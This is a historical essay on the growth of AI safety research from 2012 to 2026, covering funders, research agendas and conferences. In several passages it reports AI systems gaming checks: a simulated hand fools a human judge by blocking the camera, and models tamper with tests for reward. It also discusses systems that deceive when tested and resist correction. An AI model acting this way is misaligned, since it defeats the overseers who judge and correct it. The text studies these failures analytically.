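Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that calling a system a tool did not make the mathematics of building it safely much easier, although he granted that it might make some difference to safety. Muehlhauser added that agents were more powerful and so more tempting to build, and that even if six teams cautiously built tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Another reader observed that a person who carries out a machine's long and complicated plan without understanding it gives up most of the protection a tool offers. A systems administrator described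 how a program that reliably answered a question would soon get permission to act on the answer, because the aim was to stop it from bothering people.

The administrator's account fits what happened later. Companies first released language models mainly as systems for answering questions, much as Karnofsky had expected, and then gave them the means to act. He had also assumed, less accurately, that a tool could show people how it reached its conclusions, which large neural networks cannot reliably do.

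Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required too many particular things to happen. He argued that specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that earlier theory would be useless. Some of the institute's work, he wrote, was like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought it over 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted to gather experts who could judge which research would stay relevant as AI developed, rather than bet on one design. The case for having such experts, he said, required only that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people liked.

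That claim was more modest than the one Karnofsky had attacked, and better. The goals of AI systems are now a practical concern for the companies that make them, so his 90% looks far too high. His doubts about the theory itself have held up much better, because developers do not use it.

### The complaints about the organisation, and what changed

The rest of Karnofsky's post was about competence. He thought the institute's staff believed they were unusually rational without having achievements to match, and that they blamed poor reasoning when others disagreed with them. They had few impressive endorsements and set few goals that anyone could check. They wanted to build Friendly AI, yet spent most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books. He was also unhappy with how little they had said publicly about the theft.

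Some supporters argued that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund reserved for the cause until a better organisation appeared, because withholding money from the institute would give it a reason to improve.

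Muehlhauser had read a draft and conceded most of the criticism of the institute's past management. He had been executive director for six months and said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved it before and doing what they said. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most were pleased and surprised. He summed up their reaction as "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!" Yudkowsky admitted, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this".

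The institute had already merged its bank accounts, and several people now checked them regularly. It had won court judgments against two former employees for the stolen money but had recovered only a few thousand dollars. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, a reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser said the institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit it. Someone involved in the decision to report the theft commented that the board had expected donors to punish it for doing so, but had gone ahead partly because people who steal from charities often move from one to the next while their victims keep quiet.

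Muehlhauser replied that the institute's activities differed from its aims because a research team needed at least a few million dollars a year and enough talented people who cared, and the institute had to build a movement to get either. Within a year it had nevertheless spun off rationality training, sold the Summit and reorganised itself around mathematical research. Karnofsky's post was not solely responsible for these changes, since Muehlhauser had begun the reforms before it appeared. But the post publicly set out what the institute had to fix, and Karnofsky later said that MIRI had fixed some of these problems, particularly its lack of focus.

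Karnofsky's advice to withhold money is harder to defend. MIRI improved while its donors kept giving, and Yudkowsky said it had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had money to take risks with. If donors had followed the advice a year or two earlier, there might have been nobody to carry out the reforms Karnofsky wanted.

### Why the same funder chose AI in 2015

Karnofsky described his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had reasoned that such an important topic must have experts. Because those experts did not endorse MIRI, he thought they probably had strong arguments against it, and he guessed that these resembled his own distinction between tools and agents.

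He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risks, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, but did not seem to have reasons for dismissing it. When he skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication, he found it a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it won wide attention, and Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry. The criticisms seemed weak to him, and none of the AI researchers he read used the argument about tools. After the Puerto Rico conference he concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. No established field was responsible for the question, and he knew of nobody who had thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

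This is a good reason to stop treating experts' silence as evidence against a claim, but a weaker reason to believe the claim. GiveWell's 2015 overview of the subject shows how easily the two can be confused. Its staff were unsure whether the researchers who had signed FLI's open letter supported work on the risk of losing control of AI. If the signatories did, the staff wrote, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they did not, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern. This reasoning deserves suspicion because it treats either answer as grounds for worry. A careful rebuttal from the researchers would have counted against the danger, and GiveWell looked for one, including among senior computer scientists. But its own staff and advisers judged the quality of the rebuttals they found.

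Open Philanthropy also chose AI partly because of opportunity. In early 2015 it still ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. It then spent much of the year working on FLI's grants competition. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, that work persuaded it that AI might justify a full-time staff member, and it took on Daniel Dewey for a trial. Karnofsky had worried that Musk's gift and the publicity made his involvement unnecessary.

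By 2016 Karnofsky had decided that work on the risks of advanced AI merited funding. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the cause by its importance, how neglected it was and whether money could achieve anything. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Ten years later that estimate looks cautious. He mainly worried that people would misuse such systems, and that the systems would pursue badly specified goals in ways their makers had not foreseen.

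His biggest doubt had been whether money could help. He used to think that future AI would be so different from current AI that early research would be wasted. Now he thought advanced AI might come soon enough for the work to apply, and conversations with researchers had convinced him there were useful problems to start on. He also thought foundations were good at supporting a field patiently while it grew. The main harm he feared was that publicity would lead to crude press coverage and then premature regulation, so he wanted people with technical expertise closely involved.

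### What the history of other fields suggested

Open Philanthropy asked Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI to work for the foundation's parent organisation, to study how such growth had happened elsewhere. Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, lists eight cases: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. His broadest finding was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods and that these often worked. To build an academic field, funders had paid for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and open calls for proposals.

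He studied bioethics most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, with money from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, among others. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Bioethicists were therefore available when courts and government commissions needed experts.

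They were also ready when medical schools began requiring ethics courses. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one. Doctors had written no suitable textbooks, so teachers used one by two bioethicists.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Muehlhauser thought that bioethics' funders had done most of the obvious things and then "got lucky" with how much these achieved. Robert Baker, the historian he relied on most, compares the United States with Europe, where transplants and dialysis raised the same questions but medical societies had kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists remained secondary figures. This suggests that money can help newcomers take over a neglected question but helps much less when an established profession wants to keep it. AI safety in 2015 was closer to the American case,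 because Karnofsky had found no profession that claimed the subject. But bioethicists could do their work without doctors' skills, whereas AI safety researchers need machine learning skills, and AI researchers might not welcome outsiders telling them how to use machine learning.

Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) appealed to the public before doing much scientific work, and they disparaged scientists in the neighbouring fields of cryobiology and chemistry. Those scientists became hostile, which plausibly stunted cryonics and nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute began in a similar way, holding public Summits for seven years before its first research workshop, and its founder had a low opinion of academics. AI safety research later partly avoided the same outcome because FLI brought in established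 AI researchers as organisers and co-authors.

Other cases concerned the donors themselves. The funders of neoliberal economics invested in academic ideas for decades and succeeded, but Muehlhauser cautioned that those ideas happened to benefit corporations and their owners, who could afford to keep funding them. A small group that funded the conservative legal movement criticised its own joint strategy, changed course and then succeeded. Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly through many small donations.

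Readers can find methods to try and mistakes to avoid in these histories, but can learn little from them about how often attempts to build a field succeed. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because good sources existed, and people are more likely to write histories of fields that succeeded. To learn how often workshops and fellowships work, he would also have needed to study fields that used them and failed. He acknowledged doing most of the cases quickly, and warned that even his account of bioethics might be substantially wrong.

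### The first large grants and the OpenAI board seat

Open Philanthropy used many of the methods on Muehlhauser's list in its early grants, including funding a new research centre at Berkeley and fellowships for students. The table lists the other main grants up to 2018. The money for FHI also supported work on subjects other than AI.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Reason | Reservation or objection |
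|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI | $1.186 million | To pay for strong proposals that the grants competition could not afford | Researchers might relabel work they would have done anyway |
| 2016 | FLI | $100,000 | The Puerto Rico conference had shown that it could interest prominent people | Open Philanthropy doubted its plans for a news service and a campaign on nuclear weapons |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Its early work on the problem and its willingness to question standard approaches | Most reviewers thought its papers unimpressive |
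| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | A partnership, with a seat on the board | OpenAI was mostly making AI more capable |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | A very favourable review of logical induction | Advisers remained sceptical on balance |
| 2017 and 2018 | FHI | £1.6 million and £13.3 million | Broad support for an institute with similar aims | The university could not administer so much growth, and much of the second grant went unspent |

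The grant to OpenAI was eight times as large as the bigger of the two grants to MIRI, and it had a different purpose. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from what the money would buy. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation behind the grant, acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in AI research.

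Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have been getting the approval of a leading funder of AI safety. By Hoffman's count, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. On this view, a donor worried about dangerous AI had lent its reputation to a company that was building more powerful AI. One reply, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, was that young organisations routinely offer board seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman had treated the grant as a friendly invitation rather than a sale.

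Hoffman's objection still holds despite that reply, because an invitation can confer approval as well as a sale can. The approval may not have mattered much, since OpenAI already had famous founders and rich backers. The same discussion includes the reasonable point that it is very hard to show what one board member changed, which is a serious drawback for a donor giving $30 million mainly to gain a board seat. Karnofsky later said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had made the world worse.

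In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about as much as all the grants in the table combined.

### The trouble with having one or two funders

Karnofsky gave a few people's judgment great weight at Open Philanthropy because he thought committees tend to avoid risky ideas. This let Open Philanthropy move quickly once he was convinced, but it also meant that his mistaken guess about what AI researchers secretly believed helped keep the field's most important future funder away for about three years.

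A second funder gives applicants less protection if it shares the first one's views. When Open Philanthropy considered its $100,000 grant to FLI in 2016, it judged that FLI could probably raise the money elsewhere, most likely from effective altruists with similar values and priorities. But an applicant whose idea effective altruists found unconvincing would have been refused by several funders for the same reason.

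Financial dependence also makes criticism awkward. OpenAI and MIRI, like FLI, reviewed Open Philanthropy's accounts of their grants before publication, so both sides had a chance to soften the text. Few grantees will publicly attack a donor that could pay half their budget. Open Philanthropy recognized some of this risk and tried to limit its share of MIRI's income.

FHI's last years show that generous money from one source cannot make up for an institution unwilling to use it. The 2018 donation was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after the donor and the university had both approved it. An FHI administrator turned that amount of work into a unit called "the Oxford".

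The earlier arrangement had been no safer, because the Singularity Institute had relied on Thiel and a few other donors whose reasons nobody could examine. Open Philanthropy published its reasons, its doubts and some of its mistakes, and outsiders who criticize its grants must rely mostly on what it chose to disclose.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

Tallinn is still one of the field's main donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has distributed $141 million since 2019, mostly from his fortune, according to *OpenAI Foundation* on Longterm Wiki, which compiles figures from other sources. The fund's 2025 round came to $34.33 million, of which 86%, or about $29.5 million, went to AI safety. That is about 17 times what FHI and MIRI spent on the subject in 2014.

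Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is much larger. By June 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, according to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*. That total covers all its causes since it began, including global health and scientific research, so it doesn't show how much the organization spends on AI each year.

Governments and AI companies now pay for safety research as well. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the US National Science Foundation opened a dedicated research programme in 2023. Company spending is particularly hard to compare with a foundation's grants. Training a model to behave as people intend also makes it a better product, so a company can reasonably count the same work as safety research or product development.

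Shareholders in those companies may be the largest new source of donations. Longterm Wiki gives a valuation of $380 billion for Anthropic, which Dario Amodei helped to found after advising Open Philanthropy on its first AI grants. If Anthropic's shareholders gave away one thousandth of that, or $380 million, they would donate more than two and a half times everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund has distributed. The field would no longer rely on one or two foundations, but many of the new donors would have a financial interest in the companies whose systems the researchers are supposed to examine.

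## How machine-learning researchers came to write the agenda

Until 2016 the best-known lists of problems in AI safety came from MIRI and from people involved with FLI's open letter. In June that year six researchers, most of whom built machine-learning systems for a living, published another list, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

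### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues looked for problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They wrote about accidents because they thought that arguing about superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative. An accident happens when a designer has a task in mind and the system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective. Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often, or the system may not yet have learned enough to pursue it safely.

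Many of the examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn a numerical reward. An imaginary robot that cleans an office illustrates all five problems.

The first problem is negative side effects. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way. Its designers can subtract reward for broken vases, but they cannot list everything else it might break. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings. The crudest version penalizes any change from the room's original state, which also gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is already holding a heavy box.

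They also considered penalising a robot for gaining the power to do damage, for example by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure called "empowerment" counts how much information an agent's choices can carry into its future surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not press it. An agent avoiding empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. As a simple experiment, they proposed putting an agent in a simulated room with a block to move and vases in random places, to see whether it learns to avoid the vases without anyone telling it to.

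In reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If designers reward a robot for using bleach because they notice that it uses a lot when it works hard, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Simpler programs had already done this. One evolutionary program that was supposed to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

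Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible defences and did not expect any of them to solve the problem completely. One was the tripwire, which Jaan Tallinn had also favoured in 2011. Designers deliberately leave a weakness in the system and shut down any agent that exploits it, though a clever enough agent might recognise the trap. Amodei and colleagues also suggested testing defences in simulated worlds with a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions, to see whether the agent ignores the box and does its job.

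Scalable oversight deals with the limits of human attention. The best judge of the robot's work might be someone who inspects the office for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The designers have to use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and those make side effects and reward hacking more likely. Perhaps the robot could learn from a few careful inspections which quick checks to trust. As a first experiment, researchers could reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts at an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and see whether the program learns nearly as fast as it does with all the rewards. They could then try Atari games, and later tasks where a person supplies the rewards.

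The fourth problem is safe exploration. A robot has to try things in order to learn, but a cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Programmers can guard against known dangers, for example with a fixed rule that makes a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, but they cannot foresee every danger for a system that runs a power grid. Such a system could practise in simulation, or explore only where a trusted controller could still rescue it. A fair test would need many simulated worlds with different kinds of traps, so that an agent could not just memorise them.

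Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those in training. A robot that has learned to clean factories may use chemicals that ruin an office, or wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen one before. Learning systems often make such mistakes with high confidence. One standard correction gives extra weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. If noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech system's training data but 50% of what it will hear in use, each noisy recording counts 50 times. This works only if the right answer for a given recording stays the same, which nobody can check without knowing the right answers under the new conditions. It also fails if the training data contained no noisy recordings. Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech system on a standard collection and testing it on accented and noisy speech. The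 system might still make mistakes, but its confidence should fall when its accuracy does.

Each problem therefore came with something to build and a result to measure. Bostrom's paperclip paper had given a mathematician reading it in 2003 no theorem to prove, but a machine-learning student who read this paper in 2016 could begin an experiment with existing software. Success in a toy world may not carry over, however, because an agent that steers around simulated vases has not been tested with the harmful shortcuts open to a more capable system.

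### What the paper left out and where its ideas came from

Amodei and colleagues set aside privacy, fairness, attacks on AI systems, deliberate misuse, transparency and economic policy, though they called research on all of them urgent and promising. They also left out MIRI's questions about how an ideal agent should reason. Deception is a more serious gap in hindsight. Their robot hides dirt to earn reward, but apart from the remark about tripwires, they hardly discuss a system that behaves well because it detects that people are testing it.

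*Concrete Problems* also assumes that a system should be judged by its designer's intention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five definitions with failures of real systems. It argues that the technical vocabulary describes many of these failures but needs to cover the people and institutions around the system. The cleaning robot example makes this easy to miss because almost everyone in an office agrees that the office should be clean, whereas a hospital or a court must first decide whose wishes the system should serve.

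The list still had ties to the institutes. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had discussed a version of the side-effects problem in 2012, and the six researchers also drew on informal essays that two of them had posted online. A grant from FLI's 2015 competition supported Christiano. The people they thanked included researchers from MIRI, FHI and FLI, along with Holden Karnofsky and two of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Much of the material already existed, and the six researchers restated it in the language of machine learning, connected it to work their colleagues respected, and attached experiments.

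### MIRI's agenda for learning machines

MIRI had been moving in the same direction. In May MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on a new machine-learning agenda. They published it in July with Eliezer Yudkowsky as *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). It begins with a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. People would be happy for it to rent computers, but not for it to fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. The problem is how to write down the goal "find a cure without doing anything drastic".

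Taylor and colleagues proposed eight topics. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which maps the two agendas onto each other, four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, all but safe exploration, had rough counterparts among them. For example, MIRI used the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for what Amodei's group called distributional shift. Taylor and colleagues explained it with an old story about a neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had really learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but Thomas Dietterich told them about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a program identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. They wanted a system that would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask for guidance.

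Other topics had no close match. A cooking robot with an almost empty fridge might consider cooking the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguities would ask its owner whether cats are food, while one with what MIRI called "conservative concepts" would assume they are not. MIRI also wanted to study "mild optimization", in which a system stops once it has done a job well enough instead of using ever more resources to perfect it.

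The agendas differed most in what would count as success. Amodei and colleagues wanted measurable improvement on existing systems. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on much more capable machines, and had in mind guarantees that after some period a system would make no significant mistakes. They also warned of a danger the other agenda mostly passed over, that a system has a reason to hide a fault in its objective if it can tell that its programmers would repair the fault.

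That was the better prediction, since deception by AI systems is now a large subject of research. But MIRI's agenda had far less influence. It offered fewer experiments, and researchers had to start where little earlier work existed. It also depended on very few people. MIRI (2016) named five who would work on it that year, including Armstrong at FHI. Taylor and LaVictoire left in 2017, and MIRI scaled the programme back.

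### The meetings of June 2016

Two meetings that month brought these problems to people who had previously had little to do with the institutes. Steinhardt ran the first, a workshop on 23 June at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York, with money from FLI's competition. His call for papers (Steinhardt, 2016, *CfP*) listed Dietterich, Percy Liang of Stanford, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Critch and Taylor of MIRI as fellow organisers. The organisers asked how to make a system robust to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, how it could adapt when its surroundings changed, and how people could monitor it well enough to step in. The call mentioned self-driving cars and surgical assistants but not superintelligence.

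The participants discussed medical data, attackers who poison a program's training data, and proofs that a learned strategy meets a specification. They also recommended having a "red team" that tries to break the system. Liang thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" and that the work was excellent, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016). He was judging his own workshop, but later events partly support his view. Steinhardt and others held a second workshop that December at NIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and it had 29 papers, according to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. None of the December organisers came from MIRI. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes another edition in 2017.

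The White House and Carnegie Mellon University held the other meeting in Pittsburgh. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), some experts thought assuring safety mattered more to AI's future than better algorithms did. The organisers asked how engineers could build safe systems and how anyone could be sure they had succeeded. Their example was a self-driving car crossing a construction zone on a rainy night.

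*Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 experts for the public day, 28 June, from Google, Microsoft, Uber, several universities and government bodies such as DARPA and the National Security Council. None of them worked for MIRI, FHI, CSER or FLI. Amodei, Eric Horvitz and FLI's Richard Mallah spoke at a technical session on 27 June, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016).

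One attendee who worried about superintelligence was surprised by how few of the others took it seriously. Many of them feared instead that an accident would turn the public against AI and dry up funding. The same attendee thought *Concrete Problems* was much like MIRI's work but in different words, and that mainstream researchers had received it much better.

The White House also asked the public for comments, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts. The research company X, formerly Google X, called the five problems "the right technical challenges" for people building real products. Nick Bostrom, writing for FHI, recommended four "shovel ready" topics, two of which, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were on Amodei's list. It was becoming normal to support the research while rejecting the original reason for it, concern about superintelligence.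 AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence but called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

The official report took the same position that October. The NSTC, the White House's science and technology council, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near future whether or not the fears were justified. The council said the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to work on present ones, while paying for some research on the longer term. MIRI called the outcome "very promising".

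This reasoning made cooperation easy, but it holds only if the later dangers are larger versions of today's. Work on a robot that hides dirt may well help with a more capable system that hides its mistakes, but it helps less with one that behaves perfectly until nobody can correct it. The council also reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, which made waiting look safer than it does now.

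### The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion. It began as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of everyone, and it hired researchers who could have earned more elsewhere. Unlike MIRI, it offered people interested in safety the computing power to train large systems and colleagues who were among the best in the world at training them.

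OpenAI soon employed three of the six researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems*. Schulman had been there from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), a set of biographies for a conference that January, describes Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI and Christiano as about to join. Amodei led the safety team. Olah joined in 2018.

DeepMind built its own team in London under Shane Legg, one of its founders. Laurent Orseau, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jan Leike all worked there by 2017. The companies were hiring people whom the small organisations had already found or encouraged. Orseau had co-written the paper on interruptions with Armstrong, Krakovna had helped found FLI, and Leike had attended a MIRI workshop.

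These were small teams. DeepMind's first collection of safety tests, the AI Safety Gridworlds of November 2017, had eight authors. The tests, which any researcher can download, are simple computer games in which an agent moves around a grid. One is a version of the vase problem. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), the agent has to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings. Participants in MIRI and FHI's colloquium had already started building safety tests for OpenAI's training software in the summer of 2016. MIRI said that conversations with Olah, Amodei, Christiano and Taylor helped start that work.

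The most important early result was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in June 2017 by three researchers from OpenAI (Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown) and three from DeepMind (Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic). The paper took up the problem of scalable oversight. In its method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate neural network learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the predictions, so the person judges only a tiny share of what it does. The researchers used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward.

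The experiments also produced a clear example of reward hacking. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that to the human judge it looked as if the hand were holding the object.

Companies later used the same method to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. No other work from the early field has had nearly as much practical effect. It is less clear whether the method made the world safer, because it also made AI far more useful and so sped up investment. Amodei and colleagues had acknowledged in 2016 that progress on this problem would probably help reinforcement learning in general.

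### The 23 principles of Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second large conference, at Asilomar, with a technical workshop alongside it. FLI's guest list includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio, Bostrom, a United Nations official, and critics of the fears about AI, such as Oren Etzioni. Krakovna's slides, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (2017), show that much of the discussion was about teaching machines what people value, which was also the subject of the FLI grants to Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Christiano.

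FLI also wanted the conference to agree on principles for AI. Its staff collected recommendations from existing reports, condensed them into a draft, and sent it to participants before they arrived. At Asilomar, small groups discussed and rewrote the items. FLI then surveyed the participants on the different versions and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported, which left 23.

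Five of the principles are about research, thirteen about ethics and values, and five about the longer term. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Another is that systems that can improve themselves should be under strict controls. A third is that, because there is no consensus about how capable AI might become, people should avoid strong assumptions about an upper limit. Doubters need only admit that they might be wrong to accept this principle, as with the open letter of 2015.

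The 90% rule makes the list good evidence of what attendees could accept. But FLI chose the attendees and the first draft, and such a rule removes whatever a determined minority dislikes. Stephen Cave, who had been invited to Asilomar, and three colleagues argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that people can agree on lists of principles because the principles are so general, and that the hard questions come when two of them conflict. For example, a principle in favour of privacy and another in favour of sharing AI's benefits do not settle whether a hospital may train a system on its patients' records.

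FLI also had no way to enforce the principles. The companies whose leaders and staff attended went on to compete intensely, and the principle about cutting corners gave nobody the power to stop them. The principles may have made it easier for governments and companies to write their own, but they contain nothing as specific as the vase example and had little effect on the choice of technical problems.

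### Singapore in 2025

In April 2025 a meeting in Singapore combined the two approaches by seeking wide agreement on a technical agenda. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, at a time when many machine-learning researchers were in the city for a major conference. Participants came from universities, government AI safety institutes, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers from China and the United States took part, which made the meeting much more international than the early conferences.

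The planning committee included Bengio, as well as Russell and Max Tegmark, who had both helped write the 2015 research priorities. It drafted a text and revised it after participants commented. The final version came out in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Whereas FLI had put each principle to a vote in 2017, the Singapore text gathered research topics that participants broadly considered worthwhile, so a signature from a company or country is weak evidence of which topic it would fund first.

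The document divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It still uses the term "scalable oversight". Reward hacking falls under the difficulty of specifying what a system should do, and distributional shift falls under robustness. The document also includes the older concern that a machine might resist correction. Side effects and safe exploration are much less prominent. The largest addition is measurement. In 2016 researchers mostly asked how to build a safe system, and they didn't need elaborate tests to tell whether the cleaning robot was dangerous. Governments now have to judge systems that they did not build and that their makers only partly understand.

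### The five problems under their present names

Researchers had begun to rearrange the list long before the Singapore meeting, though all five problems remain on the agenda in some form. Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) put reward hacking and side effects under "specification" and safe exploration under "robustness", with a third heading for "assurance". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the original five alongside a later list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who added monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system.

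| Problem in 2016 | Usual names now | What researchers work on |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Impact measures; unintended actions by agents | Keeping an agent within the task and permissions it was given |
| Reward hacking | Reward hacking; specification gaming | Models that pass a test or please a judge without doing the job |
| Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Using AI to help people check work that they cannot easily judge |
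| Safe exploration | Safe reinforcement learning; sandboxing | Letting agents learn and act where mistakes do little damage |
| Distributional shift | Robustness; goal misgeneralisation | Systems that fail, or pursue the wrong goal, in unfamiliar conditions |

Reward hacking has probably grown the most. Companies now train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, and a model can earn the reward by tampering with the tests. Scalable oversight has also become more pressing, because models increasingly do work that few people can check. It was one of the main subjects at the *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), which 129 people attended.

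Distributional shift has kept the closest ties to ordinary machine learning. *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, the call for a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, grouped it with "jailbreaks", in which users trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Safe exploration has changed more. It began as a problem about robots that break things while they learn, but language models do much of their learning from text and in simulated tasks. The danger returns when companies let agents act on real computers.

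Work on side effects became more theoretical for a time. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund supported Alex Turner's work on measuring how much a system disturbs its surroundings, an attempt at the general penalty that Amodei's group had wanted in 2016. No such penalty became a standard part of training. Developers mostly rely on examples, written rules and limits on what an agent can access, which is close to the case-by-case approach that Amodei's group had hoped to improve on.

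The cleaning robot is now a dated example, because it had one job in one building and anyone could see whether the vase was broken. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, observes that safety is fairly easy to define for robots and control systems but depends much more on context for chatbots and medical advice. Nearly 200 people attended the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that July, where a common theme was the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards.

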